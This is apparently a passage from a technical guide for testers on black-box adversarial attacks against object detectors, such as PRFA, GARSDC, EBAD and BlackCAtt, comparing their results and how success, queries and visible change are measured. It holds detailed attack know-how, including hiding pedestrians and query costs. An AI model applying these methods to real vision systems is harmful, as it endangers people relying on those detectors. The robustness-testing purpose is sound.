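This works perfectly only if each half of the perturbation affects only its own object. Detectors also use an object's surroundings, so in practice a child perturbation will often do somewhat worse.

Jumps in the loss disrupt a genetic algorithm less than NES because a genetic algorithm can select candidates using only their rank. If NMS switches boxes and one candidate's loss drops from 0.90 to 0.70, that candidate moves up the ranking. In NES, the same jump could make up almost the whole gradient estimate. Liang and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm for GARSDC partly because it doesn't require a continuous or differentiable objective.

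Random search has the same advantage, but evolutionary search also keeps a population, which may help it escape local optima. A candidate that is currently worse can survive and later contribute a useful region, whereas Square Attack would discard it.

A flat loss is still a problem, because if no candidate makes the detector report a false car, they all have the same fitness and the choice of parents is random. Evaluating a population also takes many queries per round. With 20 new candidates per round, a budget of 4,000 queries allows 200 rounds, while random search gets 4,000 attempts to improve its one candidate.

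### Was PRFA the first?

At least three attacks had queried object detectors as black boxes before PRFA appeared at a conference in October 2021. Liang and colleagues nevertheless describe PRFA as, to the best of their knowledge, "the first work about query-based black-box attack against object detection".

The oldest of the three, *SADA*, was posted in December 2018 and searches for scenes that a detector handles badly. Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) placed 3D models of cars, trucks and ten other kinds of object in a computer-generated street. Eight settings, including the camera's distance and angle and the direction of the light, controlled each picture. They rendered 20,000 pictures with random settings for each class, sent them to YOLOv3 and kept the 100 combinations of settings that gave the true class the lowest confidence. They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN),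 a pair of networks that learns to imitate examples, to produce more combinations like those.

YOLOv3 gave the true class a confidence of 0.3 or less in 80.5% of the scenes from the GAN, compared with 45.7% of random scenes. Keeping the worst 100 is a form of selection, but the method isn't a genetic algorithm. Many of the settings that fooled YOLOv3 were views from above, toward the front or rear of the object. Hamdi and colleagues photographed a toy car from one of these angles, and YOLOv3 gave it the same wrong label as the rendered car.

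The Evaporate Attack followed in July 2020. It uses particle swarm optimization, in which each candidate moves toward a mix of its own best point so far and the best point any candidate has reached. In *An adversarial attack on DNN-based black-box object detectors*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2020) used only the positions and labels of the returned boxes, so the attack is decision-based. It hid every object in 84% of cases on YOLOv3 and 48% on Faster R-CNN.

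*A CMA-ES-Based Adversarial Attack Against Black-Box Object Detectors* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, May 2021) uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them, and shifts the center of the distribution toward the best. It also estimates which values tend to change together in good candidates and stretches the distribution in those directions.

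That last step takes a great deal of computation for whole images. The table of how values vary together has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries for d values, so a 640 by 480 color image would need about 425 billion. Even a pedestrian's box of 100 by 200 pixels, with 60,000 values, would need 1.8 billion. Lyu and colleagues therefore reduced the number of values to search and changed pixels only inside the object's box. Their attack hid a chosen object 86% of the time, using an average of 5,124 queries, and hid all objects 74% of the time, using an average of 6,154.

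PRFA was therefore not the first query-based attack on detectors. It might still have been the first to add a perturbation under a fixed L∞ budget using the boxes and their top scores, since SADA used scores to change the scene rather than the image, and Evaporate changed the image without using scores.

Liang and colleagues compared PRFA only with methods adapted from attacks on classifiers, so their results don't show whether it beats Evaporate or the CMA-ES attack. A tester can't tell from the published numbers either, because Liang and colleagues stopped their tests at 4,000 queries, fewer than the CMA-ES attack used on average, and reported mAP instead of the share of images on which the attack succeeded.

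### GARSDC step by step

GARSDC stands for "Genetic Algorithm with Random Subset selection and Divide-and-Conquer". Its population has only two candidates, and it works like this:

1. Make the starting perturbations by running a white-box attack on two surrogate detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD, for 20 steps each.
2. Pick a random region anywhere in the image. The regions start at 5% of its area and shrink after the same numbers of queries as PRFA's squares.
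3. Divide the region into four parts.
4. In each part, compare the fitness of the two candidates. The weaker one inherits values from the stronger and then mutates. The crossover rate is 0.8 and the mutation rate is 0.3.
5. Merge the results from the four parts, search again within the merged set, and keep the best version.

The objective is to lower the scores of correct boxes and raise those of false ones. To evaluate a single region, GARSDC multiplies each box's term in the objective by the IoU of the box and the region. Suppose a region of 124 by 124 pixels covers the full width of the pedestrian's 100 by 200 box and 124 pixels of its height. They share 12,400 pixels and together cover 22,976, so the pedestrian's term gets a weight of 0.54. The car, on the other side of the image, gets a weight of 0, so a change in its score during the same query doesn't affect the region's evaluation.

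GARSDC discards a region if no predicted box overlaps it. This saves effort but may rule out useful pixels, because the pixels that cause a detection often extend beyond its box, as the BlackCAtt experiments on YOLOv11 showed.

The two surrogates have different backbones, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image. SSD uses VGG16, an older network whose layers form a simple chain, while Faster R-CNN uses a ResNet, which has connections that skip layers. Liang and colleagues examined more than 40 detectors and found that over 80% used ResNet or a close relative as the backbone. Perturbations transferred well between detectors with similar backbones.

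They stopped the surrogate attacks at about 20 steps because longer runs fitted the surrogate too closely and transferred less well. Suya and colleagues found the opposite for targeted attacks on classifiers, which improved greatly with more steps. A tester should therefore try several numbers of steps instead of copying either setting.

### Results on six detectors

The test used COCO images, an L∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 4,000 queries per image, as in the PRFA experiment:

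| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP after Square Attack | mAP after PRFA | mAP after GARSDC | Average queries, PRFA | Average queries, GARSDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 3,500 | 1,837 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3,395 | 3,106 |
| GFL | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 3,570 | 1,838 |
| CenterNet | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 3,697 | 2,817 |
| YOLOX | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 3,220 | 2,691 |
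| DetectoRS | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 3,925 | 2,938 |

GARSDC reduced mAP further than PRFA did on every detector, by an average of 0.12. It also used about 29% fewer queries per image, averaging 2,538 compared with PRFA's 3,551. The claim in the paper's abstract that it decreases "queries by about 1000 times" refers to this difference of about 1,000 queries, not a thousandfold reduction.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the result on ATSS was so strong because the perturbation from Faster R-CNN transferred especially well to it. Both detectors have a ResNet backbone. But FCOS also used a relative of ResNet, and GARSDC saved only 289 queries there, so a related backbone doesn't guarantee a large gain.

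The attack's proportional advantage over PRFA was largest on small objects. Averaged over the six detectors, mAP after the attack was 58% lower than after PRFA for small objects, 43% lower for medium ones and 33% lower for large ones. This fits the idea that dividing each region into four helps with small targets, although the starting perturbations could also contribute.

### How much comes from the surrogates

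Liang and colleagues also ran GARSDC with parts missing, and gave PRFA a starting perturbation from one surrogate:

| Attack | Surrogates used for the start | mAP left on GFL | Queries on GFL | mAP left on YOLOX | Queries on YOLOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRFA | None | 0.31 | 3,570 | 0.31 | 3,220 |
| PRFA | One | 0.21 | 3,359 | 0.31 | 3,175 |
| Genetic search over the whole image | One | 0.25 | 3,401 | 0.42 | 3,600 |
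| Genetic search in random regions | One | 0.20 | 3,133 | 0.29 | 3,201 |
| The same, with each region divided | One | 0.18 | 3,037 | 0.31 | 3,170 |
| Full GARSDC | Two | 0.16 | 1,838 | 0.23 | 2,691 |

On GFL, GARSDC lowers mAP by 0.15 more than ordinary PRFA does. Giving PRFA the transferred start lowers mAP by 0.10, two-thirds of that difference, without any genetic search. Switching to GARSDC's search with the same start lowers mAP by another 0.03, but this switch seems to include the new objective too. That objective alone lowered mAP by 0.04 when added to PRFA, so the genetic search may have added nothing.

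On YOLOX, which has a different kind of backbone, starting from one surrogate didn't help PRFA, and dividing the regions made the result slightly worse. Almost all of GARSDC's advantage there came from adding the second surrogate, which lowered mAP from 0.31 to 0.23. On GFL, the second surrogate lowered mAP by only 0.02 but cut queries by about 40%.

When given the same start, the genetic search over the whole image did worse than PRFA on both detectors. Mutation is unlikely to find many useful changes when there are more than two million values to choose and only 4,000 queries.

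A tester could make the source of the gain clearer by also running PRFA from the same two starts and by measuring mAP on the starting images without any queries. Both comparisons take little extra work. If mAP is already close to its final value before the first query, the result mostly reflects transfer, and attributing it to the 1,838 queries would be misleading.

The query counts leave out the work on the surrogates. For each image, the two starts take 40 gradient steps on the attacker's own machine. This takes little computing, but the attacker must also have suitable models. The surrogates here were trained on COCO, as were the targets. For a detector trained on private X-ray or factory images, an attacker might have no comparable surrogate.

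### Adjusting the surrogates instead of the pixels

EBAD, introduced in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023), needs far fewer queries because the attacker computes the perturbation on their own machine, using an ensemble of surrogate models. The attacker minimizes a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses, tries the resulting image on the target, and uses the target's response to adjust the weights.

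Equal weights work badly because detectors compute their losses differently. For targeted attacks, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so the attack concentrated on YOLOv3. EBAD first balances the weights:

αᵢ = average loss of all the surrogates / loss of surrogate i

If YOLOv3's loss is 60 and Faster R-CNN's is 1, their average is 30.5. Dividing this average by each loss gives YOLOv3 a weight of about 0.51 and Faster R-CNN a weight of 30.5, so each contributes 30.5 to the weighted sum. This step requires no queries to the target.

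The attacker then adjusts the weights to suit the target:

1. Run a white-box attack on the weighted sum to make an adversarial image.
2. Send the image to the target, and stop if the attack succeeds.
3. Otherwise, raise or lower one surrogate's weight, make a new image and query again.
4. Keep the value that gives the lowest loss on the target, then move on to the next surrogate's weight.

With two surrogates, EBAD uses its queries to search over only two weights, rather than the 921,600 values of a 640 by 480 image. It also doesn't need the loss to be smooth, because it only compares the results of different weights. The target's loss must be computed from the target's output, so a score-based tester could use the relabeling objective described earlier.

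Cai and colleagues tested this on 500 PASCAL VOC images with two to six objects each. They chose one object and tried to make the detector report a particular class that was not in the original output. The L∞ limit was 10 of 255 brightness steps, or about 0.04, and the query limit was five. The surrogates were Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3:

| Method | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR |
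|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no adjustment | 11.6% | 9.2% | 9.0% | 13.4% | 5.6% |
| Adjustment only | 24.3% | 28.0% | 22.4% | 31.0% | 15.4% |
| Balancing only | 30.9% | 33.4% | 27.2% | 36.0% | 12.2% |
| Both (EBAD) | 53.2% | 56.6% | 47.2% | 57.4% | 29.0% |
| Earlier context-aware attack | 22.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 39.2% | 20.2% |

EBAD's average success rate rose from about 10% with equal weights to 28% with balancing, and to 49% when queries were also used to adjust the weights. Most of the improvement from queries came in the first two adjustments, and the success rate had nearly stopped rising by ten queries. EBAD did worse on COCO images, with success rates between 15.4% and 41.6% under the same limits.

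DETR was the hardest target with two surrogates. When Cai and colleagues used five, EBAD's success rate on DETR rose from 29.0% to 53.2%. A detector may therefore seem to resist transferred perturbations only because it differs from the surrogates the tester chose.

Under the generous success rule, an attack only needed to produce a box of the new class that had an IoU above 0.3 with the chosen object. The detector could still report the original label, so an attack that turned a "person" into a "car" could leave the person detected as well. These rates would probably be lower if the old label also had to disappear.

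Even so, they are a good reason not to treat a failed pixel search as evidence of robustness. PRFA changed only 0.2% of labels on YOLOv11. EBAD was tested with different detectors, budgets and success rules, but it shows that relabeling can be practical in a handful of queries when the attacker has good surrogates.

A separate comparison tested attacks meant to make the ATSS detector miss every object. With five surrogates, EBAD reduced mAP to 0.00 in ten queries. The published figures were 0.04 after 1,837 queries for GARSDC and 0.20 after 3,500 for PRFA. At $2 per 1,000 images, EBAD's queries would cost $0.02 and PRFA's would cost $7.

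This comparison is as much between attackers' resources as between search methods. PRFA used no surrogate, GARSDC used two and EBAD used five. With five surrogates, each EBAD query also takes about a second of computation on a high-end graphics card. If the target runs on the tester's own machine at 100 images a second, ten EBAD queries take about ten seconds and 3,500 PRFA queries take 35 seconds. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that EBAD needs extra memory and computation and depends on a varied set of surrogates. Winter and colleagues included EBAD in their 2026 benchmark.

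### Building false objects from real ones

In *Steal Now and Attack Later*, Chen and colleagues describe a latency attack that pastes pictures of real objects into the target image. The attack uses other images as well as other models. Like an evolutionary search, it keeps the patches that still produce a box and replaces those that stop producing one.

The helper model only needs to identify useful patches. Chen and colleagues collected patches with YOLOv8 and used them against other detectors. The success rate fell from 49% to 43% on FCOS and stayed at 29% on DETR. They estimate that running 500 images through a local model costs less than $3, and the attacker can reuse the collection for every later image.

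An attack succeeded if it added more than 20 objects. With up to 4,000 queries on each of 100 images, and patches from COCO, the success rates were:

| Target | L∞ budget of 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 8% | 15% | 42% | 81% |
| FCOS | 5% | 12% | 29% | 49% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2% | 10% | 21% | 35% |
| DETR | 1% | 7% | 13% | 29% |
| SSD300 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google's service | 0% | 0% | 11% | 15% |
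| Microsoft's service | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack is weak at the budget of about 12/255 that PRFA and GARSDC used, because a pasted object needs larger changes to remain recognizable.

The attack fails on SSD300 and Microsoft's service largely because its design favors patches with several small objects. SSD300 is poor at recognizing small objects, and Microsoft's service removes any smaller than 5% of the image. An attack that added a few large objects might work better, though adding more than 20 would be difficult.

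Chen and colleagues assume that processing time rises with the number of objects, and count boxes instead of measuring the delay. That assumption is doubtful for DETR, which always processes the same 100 slots, so any delay would have to come from later software that handles the extra detections. A latency test should therefore time the whole system.

### BlackCAtt: attacking the cause of a detection

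BlackCAtt, from December 2025, first queries the detector to find which pixels it relies on, then attacks those pixels. It looks for a minimal sufficient pixel set, a small group of pixels that still produces the detection when the rest of the image is masked. For the pedestrian, this might be the head and shoulders plus a strip of pavement.

A tool called ReX finds the set by covering different parts of the image and checking whether the object is still detected. It uses the results to build a map that ranks the pixels by how much they contribute to the detection, then extracts a sufficient set from that ranking.

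BlackCAtt tries changing the pixels in the set that are outside the object's box, then those inside it, then the whole set. One version picks between 3 and 15 peaks in the map and adds noise that is strongest at each peak and fades around it. When an attack works, BlackCAtt reduces the noise and the number of changed pixels to find a less visible attack.

These steps require only boxes and labels. On YOLOv11, one decision-based version removed 33% of detections, while noise around the edge of the box removed 10% under the same limit on visible change.

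With scores, BlackCAtt can also guide other attacks by restricting them to the sufficient set. Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested Square Attack, PRFA and Sparse-RS on YOLOv11 with and without this guidance, allowing up to 3,500 iterations each:

| Attack | Limit | Detections removed, unguided | Detections removed, guided | False detection added, unguided | False detection added, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
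| Square Attack | L2 | 27.7% | 24.0% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| PRFA | L2 | 17.7% | 11.2% | 55.6% | 56.4% |
| Sparse-RS | L0 | 76.9% | 64.1% | 88.2% | 73.7% |

Sparse-RS had a different budget from Square Attack and PRFA, so its much better results at removing detections don't show that it is the stronger attack. Its L0 limit let it change up to 0.5% of the pixels by any amount, which is 1,536 pixels in a 640 by 480 image. The other two had an L2 limit of 4/255 after averaging over the image, roughly equivalent to changing every value by four brightness steps. The average Sparse-RS perturbation was about 2.6 times that limit. Square Attack and PRFA normally change nearly every pixel, which the L0 limit would forbid.

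The L2 limit is also much tighter than the limit in the original PRFA experiment, which allowed every value to change by about 12 steps. PRFA's 17.7% therefore doesn't contradict its earlier results.

Guidance made the attacks less visible but usually less successful. When removing detections, PRFA changed about 10% of the pixels with guidance and nearly all of them without it. Across removing, relabeling and adding detections, guidance lowered the success rate in seven of nine comparisons. The two increases, both for PRFA, were less than one percentage point.

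One likely reason is that a sufficient set may not be necessary. If the pedestrian's head and shoulders are enough for a detection, the legs may also be enough on their own. An attack limited to the head and shoulders can destroy one sufficient set and leave the other intact. BlackCAtt finds only one set per detection, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that undiscovered sets may explain some of its failures.

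Each map also takes about 2,125 calls to the detector, which the reported query averages don't include. Guided Sparse-RS removed detections with an average of 268 queries, against 432 without guidance, but the map brings the guided total to about 2,393. An attacker can reuse the map for other goals on the same image, but based on the reported averages, trying all three goals would still take about 3,208 queries with guidance and 1,466 without. For an attacker who pays for queries, guidance makes sense only if a less visible change is worth the extra cost.

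The main tests used images with exactly one detection. Navaratnarajah and colleagues also tried 200 images with several detections. The success rates were much lower, although the researchers describe the results as similar. For removal, Square Attack's rate fell from 27.7% to 4.4%, PRFA's from 17.7% to 2.5%, and Sparse-RS's from 76.9% to 13.0%. A sparse attack built on BlackCAtt did best on these images, at 16.0%. The street photograph belongs in this harder group because it shows a pedestrian and a car.

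RT-DETR was the most resistant to attacks that remove detections. Square Attack removed 8.1% of its detections, and Sparse-RS removed 18.0%, compared with 76.9% on YOLOv11. No attack changed more than 2.5% of RT-DETR's labels. However, attempts to add a false detection to its output succeeded 77% to 96% of the time.

The transformer design may not be the reason for the resistance, because the models also differed in size. The YOLOv11 model was the "n" version, the smallest in its family, while the RT-DETR model was a large one. A fair comparison of the two designs would require models with similar size and accuracy on clean images.

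## Measuring success, queries and visible change

PRFA cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.51 to 0.21, and Square Attack removed 27.7% of YOLOv11's detections. These numbers don't show which detector held up better, because mAP measures accuracy over a whole set of images, while a removal rate measures how often the attacker achieved one goal. Researchers also differ in how they count queries and limit how an image may be changed, and each choice can make the same detector look stronger or weaker.

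### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of images or objects on which an attack meets its goal, but papers define the goal differently. Cai and colleagues counted an EBAD attack as successful if a box with the attacker's chosen label had an IoU above 0.3 with the chosen object. PRFA's condition for success uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. ASC, a vanishing attack that changes pixels along an object's outline, also uses 0.5, but Winter and colleagues note that it adds a confidence threshold that depends on the detector.

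A lower IoU threshold makes some goals easier and others harder. Suppose a box is the same size as a pedestrian, 100 pixels wide, but has shifted sideways. With a threshold of 0.5, it still matches the pedestrian if it is up to 33 pixels off. With 0.3, it can be 53 pixels off. The lower threshold therefore makes it easier to relabel the pedestrian, which requires a matching box, but harder to hide the pedestrian, because no box can match.

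Images with several objects allow more definitions. Suppose an attacker has ten street photographs, each with one pedestrian and one car. The attack hides both objects in one photograph, one object in six, and nothing in the other three:

| Definition of success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Every object in the image disappears | 10% |
| At least one object in the image disappears | 70% |
| Each object counts separately | 40% |

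Nguyen and colleagues cite a patch attack that used the strictest of these definitions. They also describe two measures called "blind degree", which fall as an attack gets better. The image-level version is the share of images in which the detector still finds something, here 90%. The instance-level version is the average number of objects it still finds per image, here 1.2 instead of 2.

The tester also has to decide which objects to count. On the VOC2007 test images, YOLOv3 finds and correctly labels 85.8% of the annotated objects before any attack. If every annotated object without a correct box counts as a success, an attack that does nothing scores 14%. On DINO, a newer detector that finds 96.9%, the same attack would score 3%. Counting only the objects that the detector finds in the clean image avoids crediting the attack with the detector's own misses.

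For attacks that add objects, "false positive rate" has two meanings. Winter and colleagues divide the number of false boxes by the number of boxes returned. Nguyen and colleagues divide it by the number of false boxes plus true negatives, which are objects neither in the image nor among the returned boxes. The first definition is easier to use because there is no natural way to count absent objects.

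### What a fall in mAP can miss

mAP gives every class the same weight. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, so if a detector has an average precision of 80% on each and an attack hides every person but nothing else, mAP falls only from 80% to 76%. The attack's success rate at hiding people is 100%. The opposite can also happen, because false boxes can lower mAP while every real object stays on the list.

The size of the drop also depends on the IoU threshold. In Liang and colleagues' results for PRFA on Faster R-CNN, the drop is 42% at a threshold of 0.5 and 67% at 0.75. Winter and colleagues use "mAP" for the value at 0.5 alone, so their percentages aren't comparable with PRFA's headline figures, which average over ten thresholds.

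mAP suits a question about general accuracy, such as how much an attack damages a photo-tagging system. If the concern is a particular failure, like a missed pedestrian, the tester should measure the success rate for that failure and use mAP as a supplement.

### Separating missed objects from wrong labels

Winter and colleagues introduced two more measures in their benchmark of February 2026, which ran four attacks on seven detectors. All the detectors had been trained on COCO, and the test images came from VOC2007. The attacks were:

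- EBAD, which tries to change labels using an ensemble of surrogates
- CAA, an earlier ensemble attack that also uses which objects tend to appear together
- OSFD, which weakens the image features a detector relies on most and strengthens neighboring ones, to cause any kind of error
- PhantomSponges, which adds false objects using one perturbation for every image

AP_loc is average precision with all classes merged into one. If the detector puts a good box on a car and calls it a boat, mAP treats the box as wrong but AP_loc treats it as right. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects for which the highest-scoring box with sufficient IoU also has the right label. These are the results for YOLOv3, in percent:

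| Attack | mAP | AP_loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| PhantomSponges | 63.7 | 71.6 | 76.0 |
| EBAD (ε = 30) | 19.3 | 64.1 | 42.0 |
| CAA (ε = 30) | 6.0 | 38.1 | 27.6 |
| OSFD | 6.6 | 5.2 | 25.6 |

CAA and OSFD do equal damage as measured by mAP, but after CAA, YOLOv3 could still locate many of the objects it mislabeled, whereas OSFD left almost no localization accuracy (AP_loc). OSFD is therefore more dangerous than CAA for a car that brakes for any obstacle. EBAD cut mAP by three-quarters but AP_loc by only a fifth.

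Winter and colleagues state that CSR equals recall, so a missed object lowers it as much as a mislabeled one. Their description of CSR as independent of localization failures therefore isn't quite right. Suppose a detector finds and correctly labels all 100 objects in a test set. If one attack hides 40 of them and another relabels 40, CSR is 60% in both cases. AP_loc distinguishes the two attacks because it falls only when objects go missing. A tester could also divide the number of correctly labeled objects by the number located, which gives 100% for the hiding attack and 60% for the relabeling one.

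CSR doesn't penalize false boxes, while AP_loc does. This probably explains why YOLOv3 had a CSR of 25.6% under OSFD but an AP_loc of only 5.2%. It still returned a correct box for about a quarter of the objects, but it also returned many false boxes or scored false boxes higher than the correct ones. The definition of CSR doesn't mention a confidence threshold, so a deployed system might not report all of those correct boxes.

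### How the attacks transferred to DINO

DINO, a transformer-based detector that builds on DETR, resisted the attacks in the benchmark far better than the other detectors. The table shows the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector lost. EBAD used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, and its range in the table covers its two versions. OSFD used one source model at a time.

| Detector | EBAD (ε = 30) | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
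|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 69–75 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67–73 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 |
| FCOS | 36–39 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR | 47–54 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | about 17 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 |
| YOLOX | 11–12 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO | 4–5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

EBAD cut mAP by about 70% on the two detectors it was built from, but by less than 5% on DINO. OSFD cut DINO's mAP by 15% to 40%, depending on the source model. The text of the paper gives OSFD's largest cut on DINO as 27.3%, but the table lists one of 40.2%.

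Nguyen and colleagues suggest summarizing a detector's results as either the average or the worst case over several attacks. Across the eight attack settings in the benchmark's mAP table, DINO lost 12% of its mAP on average and 40% at worst. The worst case is the better summary for a security test, since an attacker can choose the attack.

The paper's table of AP_loc and CSR has another error. The row for Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, is identical to the row for FCOS, including the clean values. The two detectors have different numbers in the mAP table, so this is almost certainly a copying mistake, and the Mask R-CNN row in the AP_loc table is unreliable.

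Winter and colleagues conclude that the attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors such as DINO. The transformer design can't be the whole explanation, because DETR is also a transformer and lost about 90% of its mAP to OSFD. DETR has a ResNet backbone, while DINO has a large Swin transformer backbone. But Mask R-CNN had a small Swin backbone in this test and still lost at least 78% of its mAP to OSFD. DINO also had the highest clean mAP of the seven detectors, and the benchmark didn't vary size, backbone and detector design separately. OSFD worked best on DINO when the source model was Mask R-CNN, the only source with a Swin backbone, so an attacker with a closer surrogate might do better still.

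None of the four attacks was purely score-based. EBAD sends queries, but in this benchmark it sent them to one of its own surrogates, Faster R-CNN or YOLOv3. Winter and colleagues call this setting grey-box because the attack uses the queried model's loss. EBAD never queried DINO, so it couldn't adjust its weights to suit that model.

These results therefore don't show that DINO resists an attacker who can query it. An attack can transfer poorly even to a detector that isn't robust. Winter and colleagues left TOG out of their benchmark because its untargeted version cut mAP to 1.9% on the YOLOv3 implementation it was made for, but only to 59.5% on a different one. The second implementation wasn't robust, since CAA cut its mAP to 6.0%. To find out whether DINO is robust, a tester would have to run attacks such as Square Attack and PRFA directly on it.

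### Equal budgets and unequal visibility

The ε values in the benchmark limit different things. In EBAD, ε is the largest change to any value in the final image, in brightness steps out of 255. In CAA, it limits each step of the attack, so the final change can be much larger. OSFD's setting of 5 produced changes of up to 7, and PhantomSponges' setting of 70 affects the L2 norm.

Even two perturbations with the same L∞ norm can look very different. Winter and colleagues therefore also measured Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). To compute it, a tester runs the clean and altered images through a trained network, here the classifier AlexNet, and measures the distance between the network's internal activations. LPIPS is 0 for identical images and rises as they look more different. The table gives averages over the test images:

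| Attack | ε | L∞ (steps out of 255) | L2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| EBAD | 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
| EBAD | 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.62 |
| CAA | 10 | 44 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| CAA | 30 | 56 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| OSFD, from YOLOv3 | 5 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges | 70 | 90 | 9,746 | 0.23 |

PhantomSponges had three times the L∞ norm of EBAD at ε = 30, but a much lower LPIPS. When the researchers viewed the images themselves, they found changes hard to see below an LPIPS of 0.2 and visible above 0.3. They describe this as an informal observation, so these thresholds are a rough guide at best.

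Their most striking example is OSFD, which has the lowest L∞ norm in the table but nearly twice the LPIPS of EBAD at ε = 10. Resizing probably exaggerates the contrast, because OSFD resizes each image and the team measured L∞ at the attack's size but L2 and LPIPS after restoring the original size. VOC2007 images are at most 500 pixels on a side, so each has at most 750,000 color values. If none changed by more than 7, the L2 norm couldn't exceed 7 × √750,000, or about 6,060. The reported average is 8,256, so resizing must have added further changes, and it may have raised LPIPS as well.

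Equal L2 norms don't guarantee equally visible changes, although Winter and colleagues suggest that L2 could be a better limit than L∞ because it tracked LPIPS more closely. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues added a false detection to YOLOv11's output, Square Attack and PRFA had almost the same average L2 (0.0153 and 0.0155), but their LPIPS values were 0.029 and 0.083. When they removed detections, Sparse-RS had an LPIPS of 0.241 without BlackCAtt's guidance and 0.065 with it, at the same L2 of 0.041.

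A fixed norm is still useful for limiting the search because it is easy to enforce. The tester should then report the average and spread of LPIPS across the finished images. For EBAD at ε = 30, LPIPS averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the change was much more visible in some images than in others.

Evaluators can also check whether a larger budget makes the attack more effective. Raising EBAD's ε from 10 to 30 lowered YOLOv3's mAP only from 22.0% to 19.3%, while LPIPS rose from 0.11 to 0.40. Reporting only the result at ε = 30 would wrongly suggest that the attack needs visible noise.

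The tester should measure success and visibility on the image file that would reach the detector. Winter and colleagues found that AFOG, an attack designed for transformer-based detectors, cut DETR's mAP to 13.2% at the image size the attack used, but mAP was 66.6% when they resized the images to their original dimensions.

### What "average queries" means

A failed attack never reaches the point where its queries to success could be counted, so researchers must decide how to include it in the average. *STROKE* (2026), a paper on attacking classifiers, counts each failure as the full query limit and reports the median and the successes-only figures separately. Liang and colleagues appear to have counted failures the same way for PRFA, since on three of their four detectors the averages for NES and ZO-SignSGD were exactly the limits of 4,000 and 4,040.

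Under this convention, the average mixes how often an attack succeeds with how quickly. PRFA averaged 3,331 queries on Faster R-CNN with a limit of 4,000. If p is the success rate and successful attacks took 500 queries on average, then:

500p + 4,000(1 − p) = 3,331

This gives p = 669 / 3,500, or about 19%. Other assumptions fit the same average equally well:

| Average queries per successful attack | Success rate that gives an average of 3,331 |
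|---|---|
| 500 | 19% |
| 2,000 | 33% |
| 3,000 | 67% |

Liang and colleagues report mAP and average queries but no success rate, so we can't tell from their results which row is closest. The success rate must be at least 17%, because even if every success were instant, a lower rate would put the average above 3,331 queries.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues seem to average queries over successful attacks only. For Square Attack when removing detections, they report an average of 274 queries, with a success rate of 27.7% and a limit of 3,500 iterations. Square Attack uses one query per iteration, so counting each failure as 3,500 queries would raise the average to about 2,606. The 274 is not directly comparable with PRFA's 3,331, which is a different quantity.

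An attacker who pays for queries cares about the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. Square Attack here needs 2,606 / 0.277, or about 9,400, queries for each detection removed. At $2 per 1,000 images, that costs about $19, compared with 55 cents for 274 queries.

An attack may use more queries than iterations because, as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out for classifiers, generating one new candidate may take several queries. At 50 queries per iteration, 3,500 NES iterations would take 175,000 queries. The simplest way to avoid confusion is to put a counter in front of the detector to record every image that reaches it.

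That count should include setup, such as the roughly 2,125 calls that each BlackCAtt map takes, and any queries used to choose settings or try other random seeds on the same image. A separate column should give the computing time on surrogates, in seconds. In the benchmark, generating one image took an average of 17 seconds with EBAD, 44 with OSFD and 84 with CAA.

A curve of success against queries is more informative than any single average. The tester records the query at which each image first meets the definition of success, then plots the share of images that have succeeded by each query count. Suppose attack A succeeds on 30% of images within 200 queries and then stops improving, while attack B succeeds on 10% within 200 queries and 60% within 4,000. A is the greater threat to a service that blocks accounts after 200 queries, but B is the greater threat to a camera that the attacker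 owns and can keep querying.

One long run doesn't always give the right curve for a shorter budget. Square Attack adjusts its schedule of square sizes to the total budget, so a run planned for 200 queries shrinks its squares sooner than one planned for 4,000. If the short budget matters, the tester should run the attack separately with that budget.

### How many images a test needs

A success rate measured on a sample of images differs somewhat from the rate on all similar images. For a rate p measured on n images, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

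1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If Square Attack's 27.7% came from a sample of 100 images, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.277 × 0.723 / 100), or about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 36%. The margin would fall to 4.4 points with 400 images and 2.8 with 1,000.

The formula is unreliable when successes are very rare. If an attack never succeeds on 100 images, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Such a result is therefore weak evidence that a system processing millions of images is robust.

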